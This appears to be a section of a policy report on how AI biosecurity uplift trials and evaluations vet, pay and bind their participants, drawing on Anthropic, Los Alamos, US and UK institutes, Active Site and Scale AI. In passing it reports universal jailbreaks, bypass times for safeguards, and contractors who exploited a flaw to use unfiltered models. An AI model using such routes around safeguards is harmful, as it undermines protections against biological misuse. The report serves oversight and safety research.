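OpenAI divided the subject so that no participant would learn a whole process, while RAND asked each cell for a whole plan because it wanted to know whether the biological and practical details worked together. The eight experts learned more than any cell did, because they read the plans and met for two days to explain to one another why each plan except the black cell's had scored well or badly.

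RAND's exposure was also limited because none of the 15 plans reached the "satisfactory" range and its models still refused requests. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. RAND also had no research-only model to protect, so the people in its cells knew less about unreleased systems than OpenAI's experts did. RAND's design would be harder to defend today with a model that gives good answers and never refuses.

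### Anthropic's acquisition trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several controlled experiments the company ran, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts scored the plans. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people with the internet alone.

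Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. That decision relied heavily on the company's evaluations, so outsiders who want to judge it need to know who the participants were.

Anthropic published little about the people who use its unprotected model. It calls them "trusted parties" but does not explain how it decides whom to trust. The post mentions no background check, nationality rule, NDA or consent procedure, though Anthropic may well have used some or all of these without saying so. OpenAI has published more about vetting its 100 participants, most of whom never used an unprotected model, than Anthropic has about vetting people who could use one for two days.

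The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives some further details in *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10 people each, contracted through Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply AI developers with skilled workers. The consultancy Deloitte did the scoring. The institute listed no such trials for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study, perhaps because it was looking at the companies' current models.

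Anthropic also ran a laboratory experiment in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols. The company saw no sign that Claude helped, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Eight people were too few to settle the question, and Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

By 2026 the trials seem to have moved towards more qualified participants. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's evaluations, describes them as biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. It reports that in one trial, no participant wrote a plan that the graders considered both credible and much improved by the model. Readers can roughly judge from these descriptions what the participants could do unaided, but not what conditions they had accepted.

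Hiring through outside firms leaves much of the screening to those firms, and Anthropic disclosed a serious problem with this arrangement in its August 2026 Risk Report. The report covered contractors who rate and write conversations to help train its models, a much larger group than the trial participants. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people used the contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations.

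Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. Anthropic judged that many of the vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of the company's two chemical and biological threat levels and concerns help with pulling together published knowledge. Anthropic also thought that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job as a red teamer at one of its vendors. This shows that a developer can hire through a chain of contractors without knowing what checks anyone has made. The Next Web does not name the vendors, so this is not evidence against the firms that supplied the uplift trials.

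To look for harm afterwards, Anthropic had a Claude model read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The company considered it very unlikely that the lapse had raised the risk of an attack.

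This is some reassurance, but the search was weakest in the most important case, a malicious person hired as a red teamer. Their transcripts would have been among the 378, of which staff read about 8%. Even reading all of them might not have helped, because the job required asking dangerous questions, and a malicious red teamer's would look the same as an honest one's. An organiser therefore has to check red teamers before granting them access.

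In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. The incident showed the limits of screening, since the contractors had passed whatever checks their employers did. OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, with a proctor in the room and access that ended with the experiment, would have made this much harder, but no company could apply it to 50,000 contractors.

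### What the STREAM standard covers

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card, which they publish with a new model. No rule sets out what it must contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies, and in *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposed a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

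Several criteria cover human graders and test-takers. If human experts grade a model's answers, the report must give their qualifications and institutions. For full marks, it must also give their number, describe how the developer recruited them and mention any training they received. If the developer compares the model with human test-takers, the report must state how many there were, what qualified them, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full marks, it must also describe how the developer recruited and motivated them, anything about the recruitment likely to bias the sample, and how long they actually spent.

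These details affect how a model is judged. Developers often treat expert-level performance as a warning threshold, so the experts' score sets that threshold. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a model will look more dangerous than it is if the human test-takers do badly for lack of time, tools or incentive. Screening could have the same effect. If the best virologists for a test are foreign nationals or won't sign the NDA, the remaining experts may score lower, and the model will surpass them sooner.

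None of the standard's 28 criteria requires a developer to state whether it ran background checks, restricted testers by nationality, used NDAs or obtained consent. The closest criterion covers biased samples. A strict reading could include a citizens-only rule, but the standard's example is a group of experts who all come from one research team.

STREAM requires a developer that has no human comparison to explain why, and its sample answer cites screening. In the sample, an imaginary company explains that its test fell under export controls. Recruiting only "US persons" would have shrunk its pool of experts, approvals would have taken 6 to 12 months, and the extra security would have cost too much. A developer can therefore get full credit for explaining that screening prevented it from using people, but it gets no credit for explaining how it screened the people it did use.

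Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving this information out of a report. OpenAI's five precautions can be described in five short sentences, none of which would help an attacker get past the checks. Under STREAM, a developer can already give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation. The same arrangement would work for screening.

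In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most of the benchmarks independently, and all three settled the disagreements. They then sent the results to the companies for comment.

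For any one benchmark, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even in part, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. At least one of the three reports met each of 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, so much of the missing information was of a kind that a competitor had already published. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

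Google's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models, but it gave no human scores, so readers couldn't tell how the model compared with a biologist. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close enough on the other three that the difference could be chance. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which made that comparison slightly unfair to them.

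These three companies were among the most open at the time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. The scores don't cover reports written since STREAM appeared, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. The scores also exclude uplift studies and red teaming, because the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks. Developers therefore have the least guidance on what to report about the tests that expose people to the most dangerous material.

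McCaslin and colleagues added provisional advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who had run them. They recommend submitting the plans to an IRB and reporting how the organiser defined a "novice", how it found participants, and the participants' age, education and experience. Their suggested disclosures also omit whether participants consented and what they signed.

Some interviewees raised a problem that better reporting won't fix. Organisers under practical pressure may use their own employees, or only people who already hold a security clearance, which makes vetting easy because it has already been done. But an AI company's staff are likely to be better with technology than most attackers, and people with clearances may know far more about the subject. Colleagues may also help each other during a test meant to measure what each person can do alone.

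## Los Alamos and government institutes that draw testers from vetted staff

Organisers can avoid vetting newcomers by recruiting people whom someone else has already checked. Los Alamos National Laboratory did this for a small laboratory study with OpenAI. A contractor runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The US and UK governments also have institutes whose own staff test AI models, in some cases with access to classified information.

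### The Los Alamos pilot

When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the project that July, it planned to have experts attempt standard laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could handle images and sound as well as text. The finished study used novices and a different model, o1. Early volunteers had found the video and audio distracting, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

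*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the final version. The team recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each participant had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a routine exercise for a trained biologist. The team chose this task because it resembles work that an attacker might have to do but is safe for beginners. Staff supplied the materials, kept the participants apart and watched them for safety. Anyone who failed could try again.

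| Result | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but ten people are too few to establish much. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or five people would have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

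A specialist also gave participants who got stuck enough guidance to continue, so Romero-Severson and colleagues caution against treating the completion rates as a true baseline. They think a good task for such a study is one that hardly anyone can finish without AI, but three of the five people in the internet group finished this one.

Los Alamos's human-subjects review board approved the design before anyone enrolled. Participants gave written consent and completed the training that Los Alamos requires of anyone working in a lab. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not mention a clearance requirement, a citizenship rule or an NDA. Los Alamos presumably checked its employees when it hired them, but this task hardly needed a weapons laboratory's vetting, since the bacteria were harmless and the team published its method.

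Los Alamos National Laboratory paid for the study from its own research fund, while OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Paying for the study gave the laboratory some independence from OpenAI, although two OpenAI employees provided technical help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethics review even for studies without federal money, where the law may not require it. They consider it an important step in establishing that research on how people use AI is legitimate. Review also helps when an organiser recruits its own staff, because an employee may find it harder than a stranger to refuse or drop out, and a review board can ask whether managers will learn who did. The team calls its participants volunteers but does not describe how the laboratory approached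 them.

Employees of a national laboratory are also unusual novices. A physicist who has never held a pipette is probably still better than most people at following a technical procedure. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their recruits as a diverse pool, but their results identify the ten participants only by number and group. They advise future organisers to record participants' demographics as fully as ethics review allows.

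*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one of Anthropic's acquisition trials, in which a company employee scored 91% with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average for all participants was below 80%, the score at which Anthropic would consider that the model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. One high scorer proves little, but a trial made up of such people could reach that threshold when a more ordinary group would not.

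As a rough rule for the size of these studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group with AI should have at least 100 people, 20 times as many as Los Alamos had. Few employers have that many vetted staff who are willing to take part, have never worked in a laboratory and can spare several days.

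Having a ready supply of vetted employees did not make the project fast either. The paper appeared 17 months after the announcement, and by then OpenAI had released o3, a successor to o1. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that nobody could run such a study for every new model. They proposed one or more large studies, perhaps by a group of institutions, to find the exact points at which AI helps people. Researchers could then build benchmarks from those points and test later models without recruiting anyone.

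### Clearances and classified testing in the United States

Governments classify information that could damage national security if released, and people generally need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The classified information most useful for biological testing is probably about attackers, such as what past weapons programmes found difficult or what particular groups are trying to do now. A tester who knows this can recognise when a model has solved a problem that used to stop people. RAND's red-team study deliberately avoided clearances and classified material, so it could not draw on that knowledge.

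The main US testing body is part of the standards agency NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, which dated from 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Its testers can therefore have the kind of access that OpenAI gave to 25 experts at a secure site in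 2024.

Specialists from other parts of government can join these tests, and they give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST announced the taskforce, whose subjects include chemical and biological security, in November 2024. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments, although the centre has not said how much of its biological work happens there.

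CAISI's announcement does not specify which clearance testers need, whether they must be citizens, how long approval takes or what they may say afterwards. The administration also kept the details of its agreements with the companies private, according to the news item *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

The general rules for classified work cover some of these questions. A 1995 executive order limited US clearances to citizens, apart from narrow exceptions for foreign nationals whose special expertise an agency needs. People who receive a clearance sign an agreement that still binds them after they leave the job. A tester who worked with classified material could discuss it publicly only if the government declassified it or gave permission. These rules don't determine what CAISI requires for unclassified tests, which may be most of its work.

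A clearance can take months, and evaluators often have little time before a model's release. For example, a June 2026 executive order on testing AI for hacking ability asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before the most capable models go to a first group of trusted partners. If biological testing followed a similar timetable, an agency that began vetting a virologist when the model arrived would probably finish too late and have to rely on people who already had clearances.

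Qualified people can be kept out for reasons other than clearance. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of CAISI director after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the post. The job was to run the centre, not to test models, but many people who know advanced models well have worked for a developer, and the episode may discourage some of them from joining the government.

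The centre also uses outside specialists. Its partnership with Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions chosen by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level training. Scale tested about 30 models, and they generally answered about half the questions correctly. The company kept the test data private so that models could not learn the answers in advance. That is a sound scientific reason for secrecy whether or not the questions are dangerous, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions' quality.

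The NIST AI Consortium, which includes a task group on chemical and biological security, is a more open route. Its predecessor brought together more than 280 organisations, and NIST is inviting others to apply, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. The consortium works on standards and methods, so membership does not imply access to unreleased models.

### The UK AI Security Institute

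The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, describes its conditions for staff, including vetting, mainly in *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement that closed in July 2026, and on its careers page. Its chemistry and biology team evaluates models and works with government bodies such as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Some of that work requires classified computers.

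| Check | Where the institute asks for it | Usual length of UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record check and baseline personnel check | Before appointment | Not stated |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Strong preference that recruits be eligible | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Programme manager on the chemistry and biology team | 5 years in the advertisement, 2 or more on the careers page |
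| Developed Vetting (DV) | Possible later requirement for the programme manager | About 10 years |

Some of the institute's jobs need no national security vetting, but senior posts in biology seem to need more. UK AISI's advertisement *Workstream lead chem bio* called for SC, while an older one, *Research Scientist*, required DV or the ability to obtain it. Applicants do not need a clearance beforehand because the institute sponsors those who are successful, but they lose the job if they fail to obtain or keep the required clearance.

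The institute may hire people of any nationality, so its nationality rule is looser than OpenAI's, which requires testers to be US citizens or permanent residents. Its residence rules are stricter. A French virologist who has lived in Britain for ten years could be eligible for the deepest check, while a British one who has spent those years at an American university might not be. The advertisement gives no processing time for clearances, but the residence rule could delay a scientist who has recently moved to Britain by years.

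Staff can publish some of their work. The programme manager's advertisement mentions opportunities to publish and collaborate, but also calls for someone who can balance openness against security. UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot disclose the full scope of its methods and research objectives. Its chemistry and biology team reports directly to AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The same post announced a benchmark that the team built with SecureBio and published. Civil servants are also subject to the Official Secrets Acts, which make some damaging disclosures a crime.

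### How the institute studies novices

Its novices seem to come from outside the vetted staff, though government employees probably design and run the studies. An advertisement for the team's human studies, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, describes a panel whose members complete tasks through a website. It also mentions randomised laboratory trials designed with partner institutions.

This arrangement allows much larger samples than Los Alamos had. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible set of instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with an advanced AI model as for people with the internet alone. Odds compare successes with failures, so this does not mean that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example,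 this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

The institute gives a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.8 to 7.9 for this result. It does not give the number of participants with the interval, but in a simple comparison of two groups, a range that narrow would require at least about 260 sets of instructions. The study therefore probably had far more participants than the Los Alamos pilot, unless each person wrote many sets.

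The institute also ran laboratory studies and found that novices could succeed at difficult tasks with access to an AI model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though they may also have been more motivated. The institute gives no figures with this finding, so readers can't compare these novices with people who had only the internet. It has promised to release more laboratory results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

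The institute's expert testers learn more sensitive information than its novices do. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. In one pair of biological misuse tests, six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute published these times without naming the two systems. The public can therefore see that some safeguards are improving without learning which product was easy to break, but customers cannot use the result to choose a safer product.

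Britain is creating another organisation whose staff will have special access to models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contributions include trusted access to their models. The laboratory will first work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. The announcement does not explain how the laboratory will vet its staff, and because it is independent, civil service rules may not automatically apply to them.

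### Speed, samples and outside checks

Staff who already have clearances are most useful for the parts of testing that need secrecy. They can write tasks that draw on classified knowledge, question models that lack safeguards and judge whether the answers would help a real attacker. A small group of well-informed people is often enough for those jobs, and it does not need to resemble the public. A study of how much AI helps novices, however, needs many ordinary people, who may need little vetting if the task is harmless.

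Checking the results is harder. Mingyan Liu raises this problem in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique of the June 2026 executive order. The order gives the director of the National Security Agency overlapping powers to set the classified standards for testing hacking ability and to decide which models meet them. Liu argues that technical experts outside the process cannot catch its mistakes. The order does not cover biology, but a classified biological test run by a single agency would have the same weakness.

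If a developer follows STREAM in its published report and has a government institute confirm the details it withholds, but the institute's own methods are also secret, readers must trust both the developer and the institute. Publishing the number of testers, their qualifications and the type of clearance they held would make that trust easier to justify.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the government's standards, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and limits on their outside work make them less dependent on AI developers for money. Los Alamos is one of these centres, but the Energy Department sponsors it, while Liu's examples work mainly for the Defense Department. Adding an assessor would take time and money. The assessor would also probably draw on the same limited group of people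 with clearances, so it could catch errors in method more easily than blind spots the whole group shares.

Such a group takes years to build. In May 2026 the US centre still had no permanent basis in law, and CSIS warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened its expertise. If the centre shrank, departing staff could keep their knowledge of unreleased models, and perhaps their clearances, but the government could lose the ability to test the next models quickly.

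## Active Site and Scale AI: consent and confidentiality in studies of novices

Studies of novices need more people than a national laboratory or a guarded room can easily supply, and two studies published in February 2026 recruited participants under looser conditions than OpenAI had set in 2024. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people access to a laboratory for eight weeks. Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Neither team mentions a criminal record check or a nationality rule in describing its participants. Both relied more on the choice of tasks, logs of what people did, and what participants agreed to.

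### Joining the Active Site trial

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, around the time Active Site changed its name from Panoplia Laboratories. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups came to the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week.

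Active Site advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. It accepted adults who could attend throughout, read English well enough to follow safety instructions, and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It turned away anyone who could not complete the safety training, refused random assignment or refused to follow the rules. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists no other grounds for exclusion. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, though few had done much laboratory work.

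A recruitment advertisement suggests that screening was stricter than the published criteria. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist*, which a job site reposted, offered places in a Panoplia study in Cambridge that would end on 22 August 2025. Applicants needed a grade point average above 3.5 and "no academic disciplinary history or convictions". It is unclear from the advertisement whether anyone would check the answers. The advertised start date was 2 June, more than three weeks before the laboratory sessions began, so the terms may have changed. If Active Site kept these conditions, its participants were stronger students than the published criteria imply, and readers of the paper would not know that the trial had excluded people with convictions.

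All participants gave written informed consent. The recruitment and consent materials emphasised that joining was voluntary and that anyone who left would keep the pay for the time they had worked. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for finishing. Mercor advertised $5,000 in total, including a $1,000 completion bonus, so on those terms a participant who left in the final week would have lost a fifth of the money. Bonuses like this are common in long studies because every departure weakens the results, but they also mean that participants give up money if they use their right to withdraw.

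Twenty-five of the 153 people stopped early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the AI group. Active Site counted them in its main analysis as not having finished. This is standard practice in randomised trials, so a study's results can still include people who left it.

Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every later change to it. An institutional biosafety committee, which considers the organisms and how staff will contain them, also reviewed the study. Participants trained online and in person for work at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels, which covers organisms of moderate hazard. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, trained safety officers watched over the participants while they worked.

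The four-hour course on using AI models was general and used harmless examples in its exercises. Active Site does not report giving any training in dual-use research or confidentiality, which OpenAI had required of all its participants, though Active Site's tasks made that training less necessary.

### Harmless tasks with no connection between them

The five tasks together represented the skills needed to build a virus from a genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured an amount of RNA. Active Site chose materials to make each task safe. The virus does not cause disease and cannot multiply on its own, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens.

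Active Site also made the tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous", meaning that what a participant made in one task did not become the raw material for a dangerous product in the next. The last task concerned an unrelated human hormone. OpenAI had similarly assigned a different biological agent to each of its tasks, but its participants still researched dangerous agents, which Active Site's participants never needed to do.

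This protection does not depend on anyone's honesty. At the invented rate of one malicious applicant in 10,000, a group of 153 would include at least one such person about 1.5% of the time. That person would get some practice in techniques that undergraduates learn, but probably would not master them. A record check would do little to reduce a risk this small.

Cost does not explain the absence of a check. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its co-authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. If each check had cost $100, checking all 153 people would have cost about $15,000, less than 1% of the total.

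The models were a more sensitive matter. Developers run safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, alongside their public models, but Active Site's AI group used models without them. Seventy-seven people, mostly students, had up to 156 hours each with these less protected versions of the best models of the day. In OpenAI's 2024 study, only 25 experts used an unrestricted model, and they did so at a guarded site while a proctor watched. The two cases are not equivalent, because removing the classifiers is a smaller step than removing a model's trained tendency to refuse, and Active Site does not describe its models as research-only versions. Even so, its AI group faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers.

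Active Site controlled that access by letting participants reach the models only during sessions, from laptops and phones that the organisers supplied. The laptops blocked email and messaging. Software recorded chats, searches and time spent in each application, so a participant who asked about weapons would have left a record. However, the paper describes the records as research data and does not mention anyone reading them during the trial to look for misuse.

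Making the tasks safe also made them less like a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry one project from beginning to end. Active Site's researchers therefore warn against concluding that a successful participant could have completed a whole project alone.

### What the trial found and who allowed publication

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

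| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the trial's main analysis. But the trial could have missed a substantial effect, because the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the actual rates were near 6%. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, even where it did not finish more often.

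The trial concerned skills that an attacker might want, so Active Site had to consider whether publishing would do harm. Advarra's approval could not settle this, because IRBs do not weigh that kind of harm. Active Site therefore asked a ten-person advisory board, with expertise including biosecurity, virology and national security, to assess the ethical risks of publishing. The board authorised publication.

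Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. Active Site's researchers say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They do not say whether the two representatives took part in the decision to publish. The Forum represents AI developers, including the three whose models were in the trial, and they had reason to welcome a finding of little uplift. There is no sign that the board suppressed or altered anything. Still, a board that can stop publication is more convincing when members with an interest in the result recuse themselves from that decision.

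A team of four spent more than a year setting up the trial, and METR lists ethics approval and the recruitment of 153 people among the slow steps. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's co-author therefore suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year, separately from product releases. The co-author also considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

### The 2026 rounds

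Active Site recruited participants again for the summer and autumn of 2026, this time as temporary employees. The summer advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, offered $26.25 an hour for eight weeks, plus a bonus of between $230 and $2,400. It asked for applicants with some university education and less than two weeks of laboratory experience. Citizens, permanent residents and anyone else with permission to work in the United States could apply.

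The work-permit rule exists because participants are hired as employees. A French or Indian graduate with the right visa can take part, but a foreign student without one cannot, whatever their intentions. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)*, an advertisement for a two-day trial with an unnamed AI company, set much stricter terms. Its applicants were also novices, but they had to upload proof of citizenship from one of five English-speaking countries.

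For the autumn round, which ended on 20 November, Active Site replaced a 15-minute screening call with an hour-long interview at the laboratory. It barred personal devices during work in both rounds and did not announce a criminal record check for either.

A technician who withdraws from a study loses a job, whereas a volunteer loses a pastime and perhaps a bonus. At the autumn rate, a person who attended every session would earn about $4,200 in wages, and the largest bonus would add more than half that amount. The advertisement does not explain what determines the bonus. If it depends on completing tasks, it may encourage effort, as a real attacker's motives would. If it depends on staying to the end, a review board should ask whether it keeps people in a study they want to leave.

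### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Scale AI and SecureBio's participants worked entirely on text and code, but their subject matter was closer to the hazard. They attempted problems in laboratory troubleshooting, work with human pathogens, DNA design and virology. Zhang describes two groups:

| | Non-science group | Science group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 47 |
| Background | Subjects such as English, film and psychology | Science or engineering, with programming experience |
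| Work | Many written and multiple-choice tasks over two months | Usually one coding or design task each |
| Pay | $28 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Comparison | Each person alternated between working with AI and without it | Each person worked in one condition only |

The longest task, a virology design problem, allowed up to 13 hours. The organisers classed participants as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Some had already tested language models, and Zhang's team lists "expert red teamers" among the participants. Most people who did the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay. Some of the biology novices were probably much better with AI than an ordinary member of the public.

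The confidentiality agreement was narrow. The organisers stressed that the test questions were confidential, and participants agreed not to share them outside the study. The team's published account does not extend this duty to what participants learned about biology, the models' answers, or any method participants found for getting past a refusal. OpenAI's confidentiality rules, by contrast, had covered everything in the evaluation.

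As with Scale AI's chemistry questions, keeping the questions secret mostly serves to stop models from learning the answers in advance. A few participants found questions from two public test sets online, so the organisers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early. Secrecy also keeps hazardous questions from spreading, but it would not stop a participant from passing on a dangerous answer.

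The organisers also limited participants' exposure, apparently without intending to. To prevent bias, the researchers who ran the sessions did not have the correct answers, except for the public test sets. Participants had no marked answer sheet either, so they often could not know which of their answers were right. Even with AI, their average accuracy was only a little over 17%. People with AI were also overconfident, and when they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. Participants saw plenty of biological text during the study, but much of it was wrong in ways they could not detect.

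According to the ethics statement, participants had to keep personal information out of their notes, and the questions were confidential. The statement does not mention an ethics board, a consent form or any screening. Scale AI's own summary adds that the organisers maintained participants' privacy throughout. An ethics review may have taken place, but readers have no evidence of one.

Zhang's team argued that hiding its results would obscure a growing risk, and that it had left out any detail that would help someone misuse biology. This argument is reasonable, but the team describes no outside check on it, even though the study dealt with human pathogens. Active Site had an outside board to test its reasoning, though its tasks were harmless.

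### SecureBio's terms for question writers

Experts write the questions, and SecureBio sets out its terms for them in an undated information sheet. Writers need at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research. They sign a single document covering privacy, pay and other matters. SecureBio pays them for each completed question and sets no minimum number.

Contributors may remain anonymous or be named in the acknowledgements, and people who contribute much more may become co-authors. SecureBio also removes names from the questions so that reviewers and other writers do not know who submitted each one.

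Anonymity suits this work because a signed list of hard questions about pathogens identifies people who know the answers. A hostile government or a criminal might find the list useful, and an employer or a journalist might misread it. However, anonymous scientists cannot put the work on a CV, and outsiders cannot check their expertise. SecureBio could mostly solve the second problem by publishing contributors' qualifications and fields without their names.

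The confidentiality terms bind SecureBio more visibly than the question writers. SecureBio promises to keep the questions from AI developers, who might otherwise train models on them, and bars writers from drafting them with AI tools. It plans to withhold the test from open access and reserves the right to publish part of it or none, but the sheet also says that the questions may form part of a publication. Writers who care where their questions end up should ask which statement applies before signing.

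SecureBio recruits question writers partly through existing ones, paying $200 for each specialist they recommend who supplies at least five accepted questions. A personal recommendation is an inexpensive way to get some assurance that a stranger is a real scientist. It also tends to bring in colleagues from the same institutions and fields, and the fee depends on the quality of the specialist's questions rather than their character. The sheet mentions no background check.

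### When US law requires ethics review

Active Site used an IRB, while Zhang's team reports none, and both may have complied with the law. The Common Rule applies only if the answers to several questions point the same way:

1. Is the activity research? The regulation covers systematic investigation designed to produce knowledge that applies generally. A published uplift study clearly qualifies. A company's private test of its own product may not.
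2. Are the participants human subjects? Novices in an uplift study are, and experts who only write questions are not.
3. Does a federal agency conduct or fund the work, or has the institution promised to apply the rules to all its research? Many universities apply them, or something similar, to everything.
4. Does an exemption apply? One covers brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to take part, provided that the records could not identify or damage them, or that a board has checked how the researchers will protect the records.

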